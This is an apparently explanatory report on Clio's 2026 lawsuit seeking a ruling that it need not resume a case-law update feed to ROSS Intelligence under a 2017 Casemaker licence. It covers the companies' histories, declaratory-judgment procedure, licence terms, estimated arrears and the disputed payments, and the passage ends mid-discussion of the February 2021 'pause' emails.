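# Clio's lawsuit against ROSS Intelligence over a case law feed

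## Clio, ROSS and the case law feed

On 22 October 2026 the legal technology company Clio sued ROSS Intelligence, an AI legal research firm that closed in 2021 and is trying to restart, in the federal district court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Clio wants a declaratory judgment, a ruling that states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay or do anything, that it need not resume sending ROSS new court decisions under a licence ROSS signed in 2017 with Casemaker, a company whose data Clio now owns. The main report of the suit is *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026), published on 19 November. The dispute is over decisions that courts have issued since ROSS closed. Clio is not contesting whatever rights ROSS still has in the decisions it received before then and, as Ambrogi points out, is not trying to stop ROSS from reopening.

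### Why companies pay for law that nobody owns

Case law is the body of written decisions that courts issue. American courts follow precedent, so a lawyer who wants to know what a statute or contract term means has to find the decisions in which judges have already interpreted it. A case law database stores those decisions along with each one's court, date, citation and later history, so that software can sort and search them.

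US law bars any claim of copyright in judicial decisions, statutes or regulations, so that the law stays open to the public, according to National Magazine's *The battle to free legal information*. Publishers also gain little copyright protection by adding facts to the text. West, the publisher of the Westlaw research service and now part of Thomson Reuters, once asserted copyright in the page numbers of its printed volumes. In 1998, in *Matthew Bender v. West*, the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright did not protect them. On the same day, it ruled the same way on additions such as parallel citations and information about the attorneys. ROSS Intelligence (2021) relied on both rulings in its counterclaims against Thomson Reuters. Headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that a publisher's editors write and attach to a decision, raise a separate copyright question and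 became central to the copyright case against ROSS.

A company that sells a case law database is mostly selling the labour of collecting decisions from the federal courts and the courts of fifty states, putting them into a common format and adding new ones. When ROSS Intelligence (2019) announced a data partnership with Fastcase, another legal research company, ROSS's chief executive, Andrew Arruda, said the founders had soon realised how "daunting" it would be to build, collect and update the law of fifty states.

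In January 2021 ROSS went further, telling a federal court in Delaware that there were no APIs for the law (interfaces through which one program requests data from another) and no files from which to download large collections. That was too sweeping, since nonprofit projects already gave away large collections of decisions. ROSS also had an interest in the claim because it was accusing Westlaw's owners of monopoly. Arruda's 2019 remark is better evidence because he made it before Thomson Reuters sued, when ROSS had no case to win by complaining about the cost of data.

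Suppliers say they do further work on decisions after collecting them. Fastcase described this work in a complaint against Alexi, another AI legal research company, and Artificial Lawyer's *Fastcase (Part of Clio) Sues Alexi* reproduces the text. Fastcase said it had tagged the decisions and the data about them, structured them into HTML, the format of web pages, and made their layout consistent, which took decades and cost millions of dollars. The work is real, though a company suing over misuse of its data has reason to put a high value on it. A search engine can do little with a scanned decision until someone has turned it into clean text and recorded which court issued it and when.

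Since copyright does not cover the text of court decisions, a supplier's control over a customer comes largely from contract. The licence sets what the supplier must deliver, for how long, and what the customer may do with it. If the licence lapses, the customer has no separate right to make the supplier send anything, even though the decisions are public.

Casemaker sold ROSS both a backfile and updates. A backfile is the stock of past decisions that a supplier delivers at the start of a licence. The updates, or feed, are the new decisions it sends as courts issue them. The 2017 licence priced the two separately, and Clio's suit concerns only the updates.

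A backfile goes out of date without new deliveries, which Clio says stopped on 31 January 2021. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required judges to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A research tool with nothing later than January 2021 would still return *Chevron* as good law, along with the many decisions that applied it. A lawyer who relied on that result in a brief would misstate the law to a judge and might lose the case.

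To avoid relying on overruled decisions, lawyers use a citator, which shows how later courts have treated a decision and flags it if they have overruled it. LexisNexis sells one called Shepard's, and Thomson Reuters sells one called KeyCite. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the legal software company Filevine launched an AI-based rival in September. But a citator depends on the case law feed as much as a search engine does, because it can flag *Chevron* as overruled only if the feed includes *Loper Bright*.

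ROSS Intelligence told the Delaware court that when it tried to sell its search engine, customers liked it but asked which database it used. Some feared that the database would be missing an important older case or an unpublished opinion, and that opposing counsel would find it. Others feared that a new decision might not have been added yet.

### ROSS Intelligence up to its closure

ROSS began in 2014 at the University of Toronto as a student entry in IBM's competition for applications of its Watson computer, though the company has also given 2015 as its founding year. Its founders were Arruda, a lawyer, and two computer scientists, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio. ROSS came second in IBM's national contest in 2015 and went on to Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme. It raised $4.3 million that year and $8.7 million in 2017, according to LawSites' *Legal research company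 ROSS to shut down* (2020).

Lawyers typed questions into ROSS in ordinary English, and the software searched a legal database for decisions that answered them. Around the end of 2019, an unlimited subscription cost $89 a month, or $69 for those who signed up for a year.

Arruda gave those prices in an interview, Practice Source's *LAC article exploring the ROSS and Fastcase partnership*, and distinguished there between the legal data and the training data that an AI research system needs. The system searches legal data, such as decisions, statutes and regulations, and its software learns from training data how to match questions with answers. Casemaker's feed supplied legal data, whereas the Thomson Reuters case concerns material that ROSS used for training.

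ROSS started its collection of legal data with bankruptcy law, then added intellectual property and later employment law, buying some cases from Casemaker and other law from Fastcase. The December 2019 partnership was meant to complete the collection, and ROSS announced that its platform now contained case law, statutes and regulations for all fifty states.

ROSS gave different accounts of how good its collection was. Arruda said in the interview with Practice Source that ROSS had all the case law it needed even before the Fastcase deal, which had added the statutes and regulations. Thirteen months later, ROSS Intelligence told the court that its patched-together database "just was not adequate" and that customers stayed with Westlaw because of it. Arruda was promoting a product and the company was pleading an antitrust claim, so both slanted their accounts to suit those purposes. In both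 accounts, ROSS did not gather its own case law and depended on other companies for it.

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS on 6 May 2020, alleging that it had copied Westlaw content to build a competing product. On 11 December the founders announced that they would shut down the platform on 31 January 2021. In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), they wrote that the lawsuit had left them unable to raise another round of funding and that they were running out of money. They had already stopped taking new customers. The company would survive because its insurance paid for the litigation.

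The founders presented the closure as possibly temporary. "The plan is to win the litigation, then build the team back up," Arruda wrote on Twitter, as quoted in Legal Futures' *AI pioneer closes in face of Thomson Reuters claim*. He was a little less definite with LawSites, saying that a return might mean licensing the technology to others or rebuilding the platform. These remarks were public before the shutdown, so anyone at a legal research company could have known that ROSS hoped to come back. Arruda did not say in them whether ROSS expected to keep its data contracts in the meantime.

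On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS's AI training was not fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. ROSS intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

### Clio's move into legal research

Jack Newton and Rian Gauvreau launched Clio in the Vancouver area in 2008 to sell practice management software, which law firms use to keep their client files, calendars, time records and bills. Clio ran its software in the cloud and aimed it at small firms. By 2019 it had more than 150,000 users, according to LawSites' *Clio CEO Jack Newton joins board of AI legal research company ROSS* (2019).

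The two companies were once friendly. Newton, Clio's chief executive then and now, joined ROSS's board in July 2019, and in ROSS Intelligence's *ROSS Appoints Jack Newton to its Board of Directors* (2019) he spoke of helping to guide the company's growth. Later that year the companies connected their products. This made commercial sense because Clio's customers needed to do legal research, ROSS's customers needed to run their firms, and neither company sold what the other did.

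In October 2025, while its purchase of the research company vLex awaited approval, Clio presented Clio Work, which combines a law firm's own files with vLex's legal library and uses AI to do research and suggest case strategy. A reopened ROSS would therefore now compete with Clio, using court decisions that Clio had supplied.

"Data is really the only competitive moat that I believe is sustainable," Newton said in an interview for LawSites' *Clio completes historic $1 billion vLex acquisition* (2025). Newton was speaking of competition from legal AI start-ups and OpenAI, seven months before ROSS, itself a legal AI start-up, asked for the feed back. That view gives Clio a business reason to refuse a rival, but Clio may still be right about what its contract requires.

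### From Casemaker to Clio

Clio came to own Casemaker's data through two mergers and a purchase over about five years. Clio itself signed no agreement with ROSS in 2017.

Casemaker dates from the late 1990s, when a Cincinnati attorney and the Ohio State Bar Association set out to build a searchable database of Ohio cases. Lawriter LLC ran Casemaker when ROSS signed. Casemaker's main rival, Fastcase, began in 1999, after Ed Walters and Phil Rosenthal left a large law firm to start it. Both companies sold mainly to state bar associations, which provided the service to their member lawyers as a benefit.

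Fastcase and Casemaker, longtime competitors, litigated over Casemaker's claim to copyright in Georgia's administrative regulations until they settled in December 2019. Their merger became official on 1 January 2021, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Longtime competitors Fastcase and Casemaker merge, reshaping the legal research landscape* (2021). The combined company took the Fastcase name, but both research services kept their old brands at first.

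Casemaker brought to the merger a strong editorial operation, its own citator, and a collection of decisions that reached further back than Fastcase's. In the merger announcement, Fastcase (2021) described Casemaker's coverage as often more current than the established services'. This is a seller's description, but it shows that the companies believed customers paid for fast updates.

The merger took effect three weeks after ROSS announced its closure and thirty days before its platform shut down. ROSS had bought legal material from both companies, so for its last month in business its two suppliers were a single company. People at ROSS already knew the new holders of the Casemaker contract well, since Walters, who ran the merged company, had made the 2019 partnership deal with Arruda.

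Fastcase and vLex, a research company with roots in Barcelona, announced their merger on 4 April 2023, three weeks after GPT-4 came out. The private equity firm Oakley Capital and the credit arm of Bain Capital invested in the combined business, which claimed to have more than a billion legal documents from over 100 countries. Walters told Reuters that AI was "absolutely a motivator" for the deal (*Fastcase, vLex merger accelerates investment into legal AI*, 2023). In the companies' announcement, Walters called the joint library "the ultimate training data set for legal AI" (Fastcase, 2023). ROSS had signed in 2017 to buy decisions from Casemaker, a company that served bar associations. By 2023 those decisions belonged to a group that planned to build its own AI research tools.

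Clio agreed to buy vLex in June 2025 but had to wait for approval from Spanish regulators, which came in late October. On 10 November Clio announced that it had completed the $1 billion purchase. Fastcase later gave the same date in its complaint against Alexi, although LawSites reported that the deal had formally closed the week before. Clio also raised $500 million from investors at a valuation of $5 billion.

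Walters and Rosenthal took senior roles at Clio along with vLex's founders, so the executives who dealt with ROSS before and after it closed joined the company that is now suing it. When ROSS shut down, it had arranged for its customers to move to one of three other research services. Two of them, Fastcase and vLex, now belong to Clio.

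## How ROSS asked for the feed back and Clio went to court

### From an email to a lawsuit

Arruda started the exchange on 18 June 2026 by emailing Newton, who had joined ROSS's board seven years earlier. According to Ambrogi, whose report draws on Clio's complaint, Arruda wrote that "we're in the process of restarting ROSS operations and want to resume our agreement". He also asked how much ROSS owed and what the updates would cost each quarter from then on.

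Arruda was claiming a much stronger position than a new customer would have, because he asked to resume an old agreement. A supplier can generally refuse to sell to a competitor or set any price it likes. But if the 2017 licence was still in force, Clio had to deliver new decisions on terms that Casemaker had accepted nine years before. The email was also risky for ROSS, because by asking what ROSS owed, Arruda came close to accepting that some payments were outstanding.

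Clio refused to turn the feed back on. ROSS answered that refusing would breach a contract that ran until 2029, and the two sides argued by email and through lawyers for four months.

On 24 September Newton sent ROSS a notice of breach. The 2017 licence has a notice and cure term, which ROSS reads as barring Clio from cancelling until it has given written warning and 30 days to fix the breach. Newton stated that he did not concede that Clio had to give notice at all. Lawyers often advise sending a notice anyway, so that if a judge later decides the contract required one, Clio can say that it sent it.

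Arruda replied to the notice the same day. He wrote that ROSS "hereby tenders cure", meaning that it was offering to remedy the breach, and asked for an invoice. Clio declined to send one. Billing ROSS under the contract would have made it hard for Clio to argue later that the contract was dead. But ROSS sent no money with its offer, and Clio can argue that a promise to pay on receipt of an invoice is not a cure.

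Five days later, ROSS lost its copyright appeal against Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called ROSS a "now-defunct" start-up while its co-founder was pressing Clio for the data to reopen it.

Joshua Hafenbrack of the law firm Cozen O'Connor set out ROSS's position in a letter of 5 October. He wrote that Arruda had spoken with Fastcase executives, including Walters, then its chief executive, and understood from them that the agreement was on pause and that ROSS could pay its arrears when it restarted. Jess Krannich of Wilson Sonsini replied for Clio on 16 October that "Fastcase regarded the commercial relationship as over." Both lawyers were describing what people at Fastcase thought in 2021. Walters, who could say what the company's view was, has since joined Clio.

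During these exchanges, Arruda warned that ROSS's counsel would take "next steps". Clio sued on 22 October, six days after Krannich's letter, in case 26-cv-03537.

Clio sued 28 days after Newton's notice. If the 30-day cure period began on 24 September, it had two days left. The timing doesn't hurt Clio's main argument, that it owed ROSS no notice after years without payment. But it weakens Clio's fallback argument, because ROSS can say that Clio refused its money and then sued before the time to pay had run out.

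### What Clio wants the court to rule

Clio is asking for a ruling that it need not deliver any decision issued since ROSS shut down. ROSS would need the decisions of the past five years as well as new ones as they are issued, and Clio says it owes neither. ROSS says that renewals kept the licence alive, but in the complaint Clio "disputes that any such renewal occurred or obligates it to resume delivering Updates".

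The suit does not affect the backfile, and ROSS could reopen with newer decisions from another supplier. A win for Clio would deny ROSS only one source of updates, on old terms.

Clio argues that it doesn't have to perform the agreement because ROSS missed payments, but it isn't claiming the fees it says ROSS failed to pay either. A claim for fees after January 2021 would have undercut its case, because ROSS could owe them only if the agreement had continued after the shutdown.

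### How a declaratory suit works

In an ordinary contract case, the party that claims a breach sues for money or for an order to perform. Here that party would be ROSS. Until ROSS sued, Clio had to either supply a rival to which it thought it owed nothing or refuse and risk growing damages. The Declaratory Judgment Act of 1934 lets a party that expects a lawsuit go to federal court first and ask what its obligations are.

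The Act applies only to "a case of actual controversy", because the US Constitution does not let federal courts give advice on hypothetical questions. The leading decision on what counts is the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *MedImmune v. Genentech*. Genentech had told MedImmune, a drug maker, that it owed royalties on its main product under a patent licence. MedImmune believed the patent was invalid but paid under protest, because losing an infringement case could have stopped its sales. Genentech argued that there was no live dispute while MedImmune kept paying. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that MedImmune did not have to break the licence before it could sue. The Court asked whether the facts as a whole showed a substantial dispute between parties with opposed legal interests, immediate and real enough to justify a ruling.

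Clio meets that test more easily than MedImmune did. ROSS had demanded the feed, Clio had refused it, a lawyer had put ROSS's claim in writing and Arruda had hinted at a lawsuit. The same suit might have been premature on 18 June, when Arruda had asked to resume the agreement but Clio had not yet refused.

A case needs more than a real dispute to get into federal court. The Act adds a remedy but does not expand which cases federal courts may hear, so a judge asks whether a federal court could have heard the lawsuit that the declaration is meant to prevent. ROSS's claim would be for breach of a private contract, which is a matter of state law. Federal courts can hear such a claim if more than $75,000 is at stake and either the two sides are citizens of different states or one is American and the other foreign.

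Since Clio is not asking for money, the court would look at what the disputed right is worth. The updates cost $50,000 a year under the 2017 licence, and ROSS says the current term has about three years left, so the fees alone come to roughly $150,000. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, lets judges use the value to whichever side has more at stake, so Clio should easily meet the threshold.

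The parties' citizenship might keep the case out of federal court. A corporation is a citizen both of the place that incorporated it and of the place from which its officers run it. Clio is a Vancouver-area company, and ROSS in 2019 had its headquarters in Silicon Valley and a research office in Toronto, according to LawSites. If Clio sued in the name of a Canadian company and ROSS's officers now ran it from Toronto, both would count as Canadian and the federal court could not hear the case. Appeals courts also disagree about where a company that has stopped operating has its main office. Neither side can waive the citizenship requirement, and a judge who finds the problem late must still dismiss the case. Clio could then start again in a Virginia state court, since Virginia has its own declaratory judgment law.

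Even with jurisdiction, the judge can decline to rule. The Act provides that a court "may" declare the parties' rights, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wilton v. Seven Falls* (1995) that this gives trial judges wide discretion. Judges in the Fourth Circuit ask whether a ruling would settle the legal relationship and end the uncertainty, and whether the plaintiff is engaged in "procedural fencing", using the Act mainly to get the dispute into a favorable court.

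When two parties sue each other in different courts over the same matter, federal judges usually let the earlier case go ahead. Many make an exception if the first party sued only because it knew the other was about to, as when a letter announces a lawsuit by a given date and the recipient files the day before. ROSS could argue that this exception applies, since Clio filed soon after Arruda's threat. Clio may also have chosen the Eastern District of Virginia because it is known for bringing civil cases to trial quickly.

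The objection looks weak on the known facts. The phrase "next steps" did not specify a court or a date. ROSS had also gone four months without suing, and a party with a claim cannot expect the other side to wait indefinitely. The objection would be stronger if ROSS brought its own case elsewhere, because a judge would then have to choose between the two cases. No report has mentioned such a case.

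ROSS could make a stronger argument for declining. Declaratory judgments are meant to guide what parties do next, and some judges refuse them when the alleged breach is complete and the injured party could sue for damages. ROSS could say that Clio broke the contract by refusing in the summer of 2026, leaving only past conduct to judge. But supplying a feed is a continuing duty. If ROSS is right about the licence, Clio has to send decisions until 2029, and a ruling now would settle whether it must start.

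A declaratory judgment binds the parties like any other final judgment, and the loser can appeal, here to the Fourth Circuit. If Clio wins, ROSS cannot bring the same claim in another court.

### What ROSS can do in reply

ROSS could first try to avoid being sued in Virginia. A court there has power over an out-of-state company only if the company has enough connection with Virginia or has agreed to be sued there. Commercial contracts often settle this with a clause naming the courts that will hear any dispute. Without such a clause, ROSS could ask the judge to dismiss the suit or move it to a court nearer its base.

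If the case stays where it is, ROSS will almost certainly have to bring its own claim for breach as a counterclaim. The federal rules require a defendant to raise any claim that arises from the same events as the plaintiff's, and a defendant that holds one back usually loses it. ROSS also needs a counterclaim to get damages or an order to deliver the feed, because defeating Clio's request would establish at most that the licence still binds Clio.

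Damages would be hard to prove. ROSS would have to show with reasonable certainty what it had lost without the updates, and it has had no product on the market since January 2021. An order to deliver the feed, called specific performance, would be worth more to a company that wants to reopen. Courts grant such an order only when money would not make up for the breach, so ROSS would have to show that it could not buy an equivalent feed elsewhere. Clio cannot keep these questions from a jury by suing first. In *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a defendant does not lose its right to a jury merely because the other side sued first for a declaration.

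Alexi, the AI research company that Fastcase sued in 2025, has already used some of these tools against the same corporate group. In its answer, Alexi (2026) brought counterclaims against Fastcase and added vLex and Themis Solutions, which trades as Clio, as parties. ROSS might likewise want to add Fastcase, since ROSS relies on what Fastcase's executives said in 2021.

On 10 December 2025, Alexi had also asked for two short-term emergency orders, a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, to keep its licensed access to Fastcase's data during the case, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). To get a preliminary injunction, a party must show that it will probably win, that without the injunction it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest are on its side.

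ROSS would have a harder time with such a request. Alexi wanted to restore the arrangement that existed just before the lawsuit, and judges are more willing to preserve a recent arrangement than to create a new one. ROSS has gone without the feed since January 2021. It also waited through the summer after asking for the data in June, and courts tend to treat delay as a sign that the harm is not urgent.

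### ROSS's relaunch and the state of the case

The main evidence for the relaunch is Arruda's statement in a June email that ROSS was "in the process" of restarting. Press reports give no launch date, investors or staff, and no indication of whether the new product would resemble the old search engine. Arruda's wording could describe a funded team or one founder making enquiries.

Arruda had talked of a return since the closure. The Logic's *‘We’re still writing our legacy’* quotes a mid-December 2020 Twitter post in which he mentioned "the lawsuit that put our operations on pause". At that time he planned to win the lawsuit before returning, but by June 2026 he had stopped waiting for a win. The trial judge had ruled largely for Thomson Reuters in 2025, and the appeal was still pending when Arruda wrote to Newton.

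The copyright case has since gone further against ROSS. The appeals court gave it until 3 November to ask for a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). ROSS then asked the full court to hear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported. The court refused on 2 December, and ROSS's lawyers say they will petition the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). These setbacks may make it hard for ROSS to persuade investors, whatever happens in Virginia.

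By 5 December 2026, the press had reported no response from ROSS and no order from the judge in the Virginia case. That is normal at this stage. Clio has 90 days from filing, until 20 January 2027, to formally deliver the complaint to ROSS, which then has 21 days to respond. A defendant in the United States that agrees to skip formal delivery has 60 days from the date of the request, so even if Clio had made that request on the day it sued, ROSS's answer would not be due until 21 December. If ROSS missed its deadline, Clio could ask for a default judgment, but ROSS seems unlikely to miss it, since it had a lawyer working on the dispute before Clio sued.

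## What the 2017 licence gave ROSS and what ROSS paid

ROSS signed the licence on 27 September 2017 with Lawriter LLC, the company that traded as Casemaker. Ambrogi reports that ROSS paid $900,000 for the backfile and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates, in quarterly instalments of $12,500. According to Clio's complaint, the licence to the backfile was perpetual. The licence to the updates lasted three years and renewed automatically for another three unless ROSS gave notice to end it.

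Most of what ROSS paid was for the backfile, the archive of past decisions. It cost $900,000, about a tenth of what ROSS raised from investors in 2017. Updates cost about $50,000 a year, roughly what sixty lawyers later paid annually for ROSS's $69-a-month plan.

ROSS Intelligence told the Delaware court in January 2021 that Casemaker and Fastcase would sell their databases without their search tools, even to a competitor, whereas Westlaw sold the two only together. ROSS had its own search software and needed only a database. ROSS's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025), filed in the copyright case, describes the company's engine as searching millions of opinions "purchased from Casemaker". "Purchased" is imprecise, because ROSS got copies of the decisions and permission to use them on the contract's terms, which differ for the backfile and the updates.

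### Why ROSS can lose the updates and keep the backfile

ROSS paid for the backfile in full and Casemaker delivered it, so that part of the bargain is complete. The updates are a continuing exchange of decisions for payment. Judges treat a contract as divisible when the parties gave each part its own price, and a breach of one part then need not undo the other. The 2017 licence set separate prices for the backfile and the updates, which suggests that it is divisible.

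"Perpetual" means that the licence has no end date, but a supplier may still be able to cancel a perpetual licence for breach, so careful customers also ask for the word "irrevocable". If the 2017 licence let Casemaker cancel everything over unpaid update fees, ROSS could lose the backfile too, though Clio has not tried to cancel ROSS's rights to it.

Software companies have long sold their products in a similar way, with a licence to the program and a separate, renewable maintenance contract. In one contract that came before the New York courts in 2025, maintenance cost $59,717 a year, and the supplier could change the fee at renewal.

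The renewable part of a licence can be harder for customers to keep after a takeover. When Broadcom bought the software company VMware, it refused to renew support for products that AT&T had licensed, and AT&T sued. Broadcom said a clause in an older document allowed VMware to withdraw support, while AT&T's right to renew was in a later amendment, according to Slaughter and May's *AT&T v Broadcom VMware are you ready for renewal*. The law firm advises customers to read their renewal rights as the supplier would, looking for any wording that could create doubt. ROSS would have to read every document it signed with Casemaker in the same way.

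Whether ROSS can keep using the decisions it received as updates between September 2017 and January 2021 is less clear. If ROSS could use them only while the update licence lasted, its permanent collection would stop in 2017. A contract can avoid this by making each update part of the database on delivery. If the update licence has ended, ROSS would need such a term to keep using the updates. Clio does not address this point in its suit.

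### The renewal dates

If the first three-year term began on the day ROSS signed, it ended on 26 September 2020. New terms would begin on 27 September in 2020, 2023 and 2026, and the 2026 term would end on 26 September 2029. This is the basis for ROSS's claim that the agreement runs through 2029.

The term could have started on a day other than 27 September 2017, the only date Ambrogi gives. In the New York contract, the first maintenance period ran from the order's effective date, and a data supplier might start the update term only after delivering the backfile. But by ROSS's own count of renewals, the term could not have started much later. If it had started in January 2018, for example, the third renewal would not come until January 2027, and ROSS could not say that the agreement had already renewed in 2026.

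Only the 2020 renewal date came while ROSS was still receiving the feed. By September 2023, its platform had been offline for more than two and a half years. The 2026 date came three days after Newton sent ROSS the notice of breach. The main legal question in the case is whether the agreement was still in force and could renew on any of these dates.

According to the complaint, ROSS could stop a renewal by giving notice, and nothing suggests that Casemaker could. If it couldn't, Casemaker would have had to keep supplying updates for as long as ROSS wanted them and kept paying.

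If ROSS forgot to cancel before the licence renewed, it would owe another three years' fees, or $150,000. LexisNexis's subscription agreement for Juris, a billing program for law firms, also has a three-year first term, but it then renews for one year at a time, so a customer who forgets to cancel owes only one more year's fees.

### What ROSS would owe

The arrears can only be estimated without an invoice from Clio. The figures below are based on the assumptions that the fee stayed at $50,000 a year, that ROSS owed it even when no updates arrived, and that no interest is charged. Clio alleges that ROSS had stopped paying by the middle of 2020, so the figures use 1 July 2020 as the date payments stopped.

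| Period | Months | Fees | Updates delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to January 2021 | 7 | $29,167 | Yes |
| February 2021 to September 2026 | 68 | $283,333 | No |
| October 2026 to September 2029 | 36 | $150,000 | In dispute |

If ROSS stopped paying in mid-2020, it missed 25 quarterly instalments through the third quarter of 2026, totalling $312,500. If it was paid up until it closed on 31 January 2021, the arrears are about $283,000. Paying the larger sum and then completing the term ROSS says it is now in would cost $462,500.

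Even on Clio's dates, only about $29,000 of the arrears is for decisions that ROSS received. The rest is for 68 months in which nobody sent ROSS any decisions. ROSS would get something for that money only if Clio also delivered the decisions from those months.

ROSS has not said publicly how much it thinks it owes. Hafenbrack referred only to "the back-due amounts". He may have meant every instalment since 2020, or only what was overdue when ROSS closed. The overdue amount would be about $29,000 according to Clio, or nothing if ROSS had paid every bill.

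The true figures could be higher. Morgan Lewis' *Top 5 Issues Customers Should Consider in SaaS Agreement Renewals* (2026) warns that suppliers often combine automatic renewal with yearly price rises. Ambrogi mentions no such term in the 2017 licence, but a rise of 3% a year from the start would lift the cost of the 2026–2029 term from $150,000 to about $202,000. Arruda does not seem to have assumed that the old price still applied, since he asked in June what the updates would cost.

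ROSS could also owe interest. Under the Juris agreement, overdue payments accrue interest at 1.5% a month. If the 2017 licence had the same rate, and each instalment fell due at the start of its quarter, simple interest to the end of September 2026 would add about $183,000 to the $312,500. But Fastcase and ROSS had discussed pausing invoices in 2021, and ROSS could argue that it owed no interest on invoices that were never sent.

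### The nine wire transfers

ROSS says it paid every invoice it received and points to nine wire transfers in 2019 and 2020. Clio says those payments were for a separate 2018 licence that covered statutes and regulations.

The number of transfers doesn't match the number of update fee instalments. Two years of quarterly billing produce eight instalments, and ROSS would have paid only six of them if it stopped in mid-2020. A ninth transfer could have been a late payment for 2018, or ROSS could have split one instalment in two. Some transfers may have been for something else.

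Clio's account also has a gap. Its complaint says that ROSS stopped making the quarterly payments in 2020, which implies that it had paid until about then. If all nine transfers in 2019 and 2020 were for statutes and regulations, either ROSS paid for the updates in some other way or it stopped paying earlier than Clio alleges. Clio may have records of other payments, but Ambrogi's report mentions none.

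The name of the recipient on each transfer would help show what the payment was for. Casemaker and Fastcase were separate companies until 1 January 2021, so a payment to Fastcase in 2019 or 2020 was probably not for Casemaker's updates. ROSS had other reasons to pay Fastcase, and in its January 2021 pleading it called their 2019 partnership "a large investment". A payment to Casemaker would prove less, because Casemaker may also have granted the 2018 licence. Press reports do not name the licensor.

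The amounts transferred might settle the question. Transfers of $12,500 every three months would support ROSS, unless the 2018 licence had the same price and schedule, while irregular sums would favour Clio.

The invoices would be the best evidence, as they should show the licence and the period each bill covered. The court could compare them with the reference ROSS's bank attached to each transfer and with Casemaker's accounts, which should show how it recorded the money. US banks generally have to keep wire transfer records for only five years, so the companies' own files may now matter more than the banks'.

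Casemaker's accounts could be decisive if ROSS owed it money under both licences. Under a long-standing rule of contract law, a customer with two debts to the same supplier may choose which one a payment reduces, and the supplier may choose if the customer doesn't. Casemaker could therefore have credited an unlabelled payment to the statutes licence and left the update fees unpaid.

ROSS's claim that it paid every invoice it received is also narrower than a claim that it paid everything it owed. ROSS could blame a missed payment on a missing invoice if the licence made payment due only after invoicing, but not if it set fixed payment dates. In February 2021 a Fastcase executive asked Arruda whether Fastcase should keep sending invoices, which suggests that it had been sending them until then. Invoices from the second half of 2020, if any exist, would therefore be the first to look for.

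The disputed payments for 2020 and January 2021 come to only about $29,000, but they matter because Clio says that ROSS was already in breach before anyone discussed a pause. If ROSS had paid every bill until it closed, Clio would have to rely on the years after the shutdown to show a breach, when Fastcase had stopped asking for money.

### How Clio came to hold the contract

A company can take on another company's existing contracts without signing anything with the customer. If it buys the other company's shares, the company that signed the contract still exists and remains bound, but the new owner does not become a party. If two companies merge into one, by law the surviving company takes over the contracts and debts of both. A buyer that acquires only assets, such as a database, generally takes on only the contracts it agrees to take.

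Journalists often also call a share purchase a "merger", so press reports of the Casemaker and vLex mergers do not show who now holds the 2017 licence. Lawriter may still exist as a subsidiary and be the party to the licence, the licence may have passed to Fastcase, or Clio may have moved it to another company in the group.

Clio did not become a party to the subsidiaries' contracts just by buying the group, as the Alexi case shows. Fastcase sued in its own name over its data licence after Clio had bought the group, and Alexi had to add vLex and Clio's operating company as separate parties.

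In the ROSS case, though, Clio does not appear to dispute that it is the successor, and Ambrogi reports no such argument. Clio says that ROSS's breach excuses it from performing further, which assumes that it would otherwise have to perform. If Clio thought the licence bound only Lawriter or Fastcase, it could have told ROSS to ask them for the feed.

The customer is still ROSS, which continued to exist as a company after its platform shut down. Its 2025 petition states that it had no parent corporation. ROSS knew that its supplier had changed by 25 January 2021, when it mentioned the merger of Casemaker and Fastcase in a footnote to its pleading, so it would struggle to argue that it did not know whom to pay.

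Clio has a reason to make sure the company that holds the licence is in the case. If Lawriter or Fastcase still holds it and is not a party, ROSS could lose to Clio in Virginia and then try to bring the same claim against that subsidiary. Clio would argue that the first ruling protected the whole group, but it would have to win that argument in a second lawsuit.

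## Whether the agreement survived five years without payment

ROSS has a right to the feed only if the 2017 licence still binds Clio and ROSS can still enforce it. State contract law decides both points, but no press report names the state whose law governs the licence. Commercial contracts usually specify the governing law. If this licence doesn't, the federal court will apply Virginia's rules for choosing between states' laws. Virginia's contract law is therefore a reasonable example to use, though another state's law could lead to different answers.

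The Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000), or UCITA, covers agreements to license electronic text, data and collections of them, so it appears to cover a feed of court decisions. Maryland is the only other state that adopted UCITA, and judges have had few chances to interpret it. According to *Damages under the Virginia Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2009), the first case decided under it ended in December 2008, when an Alexandria jury awarded $1.14 million against a website developer. Companies can also contract around most of its rules, although the Code of Virginia's *Variation by agreement; commercial practice* does not let them disclaim the duty of good faith. Virginia's ordinary judge-made contract law may therefore matter as much as the statute.

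### What Fastcase and Arruda agreed in February 2021

On 9 February 2021, nine days after ROSS's platform shut down, Christina Steinbrecker Jack, then Fastcase's vice president of product and content, emailed Arruda to ask whether Fastcase should keep sending invoices. In the exchange, which Ambrogi quotes, she wrote, "Our expectation is that we should pause invoicing," and Arruda replied, "Yes, things are on pause for now as we fight the good fight".

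ROSS contends that these emails confirmed a mutual suspension of the agreement while it fought Thomson Reuters. Clio says they concerned only invoices. It also says that nobody at Casemaker or Fastcase agreed to suspend ROSS's obligations, and that only a signed writing can change the licence.

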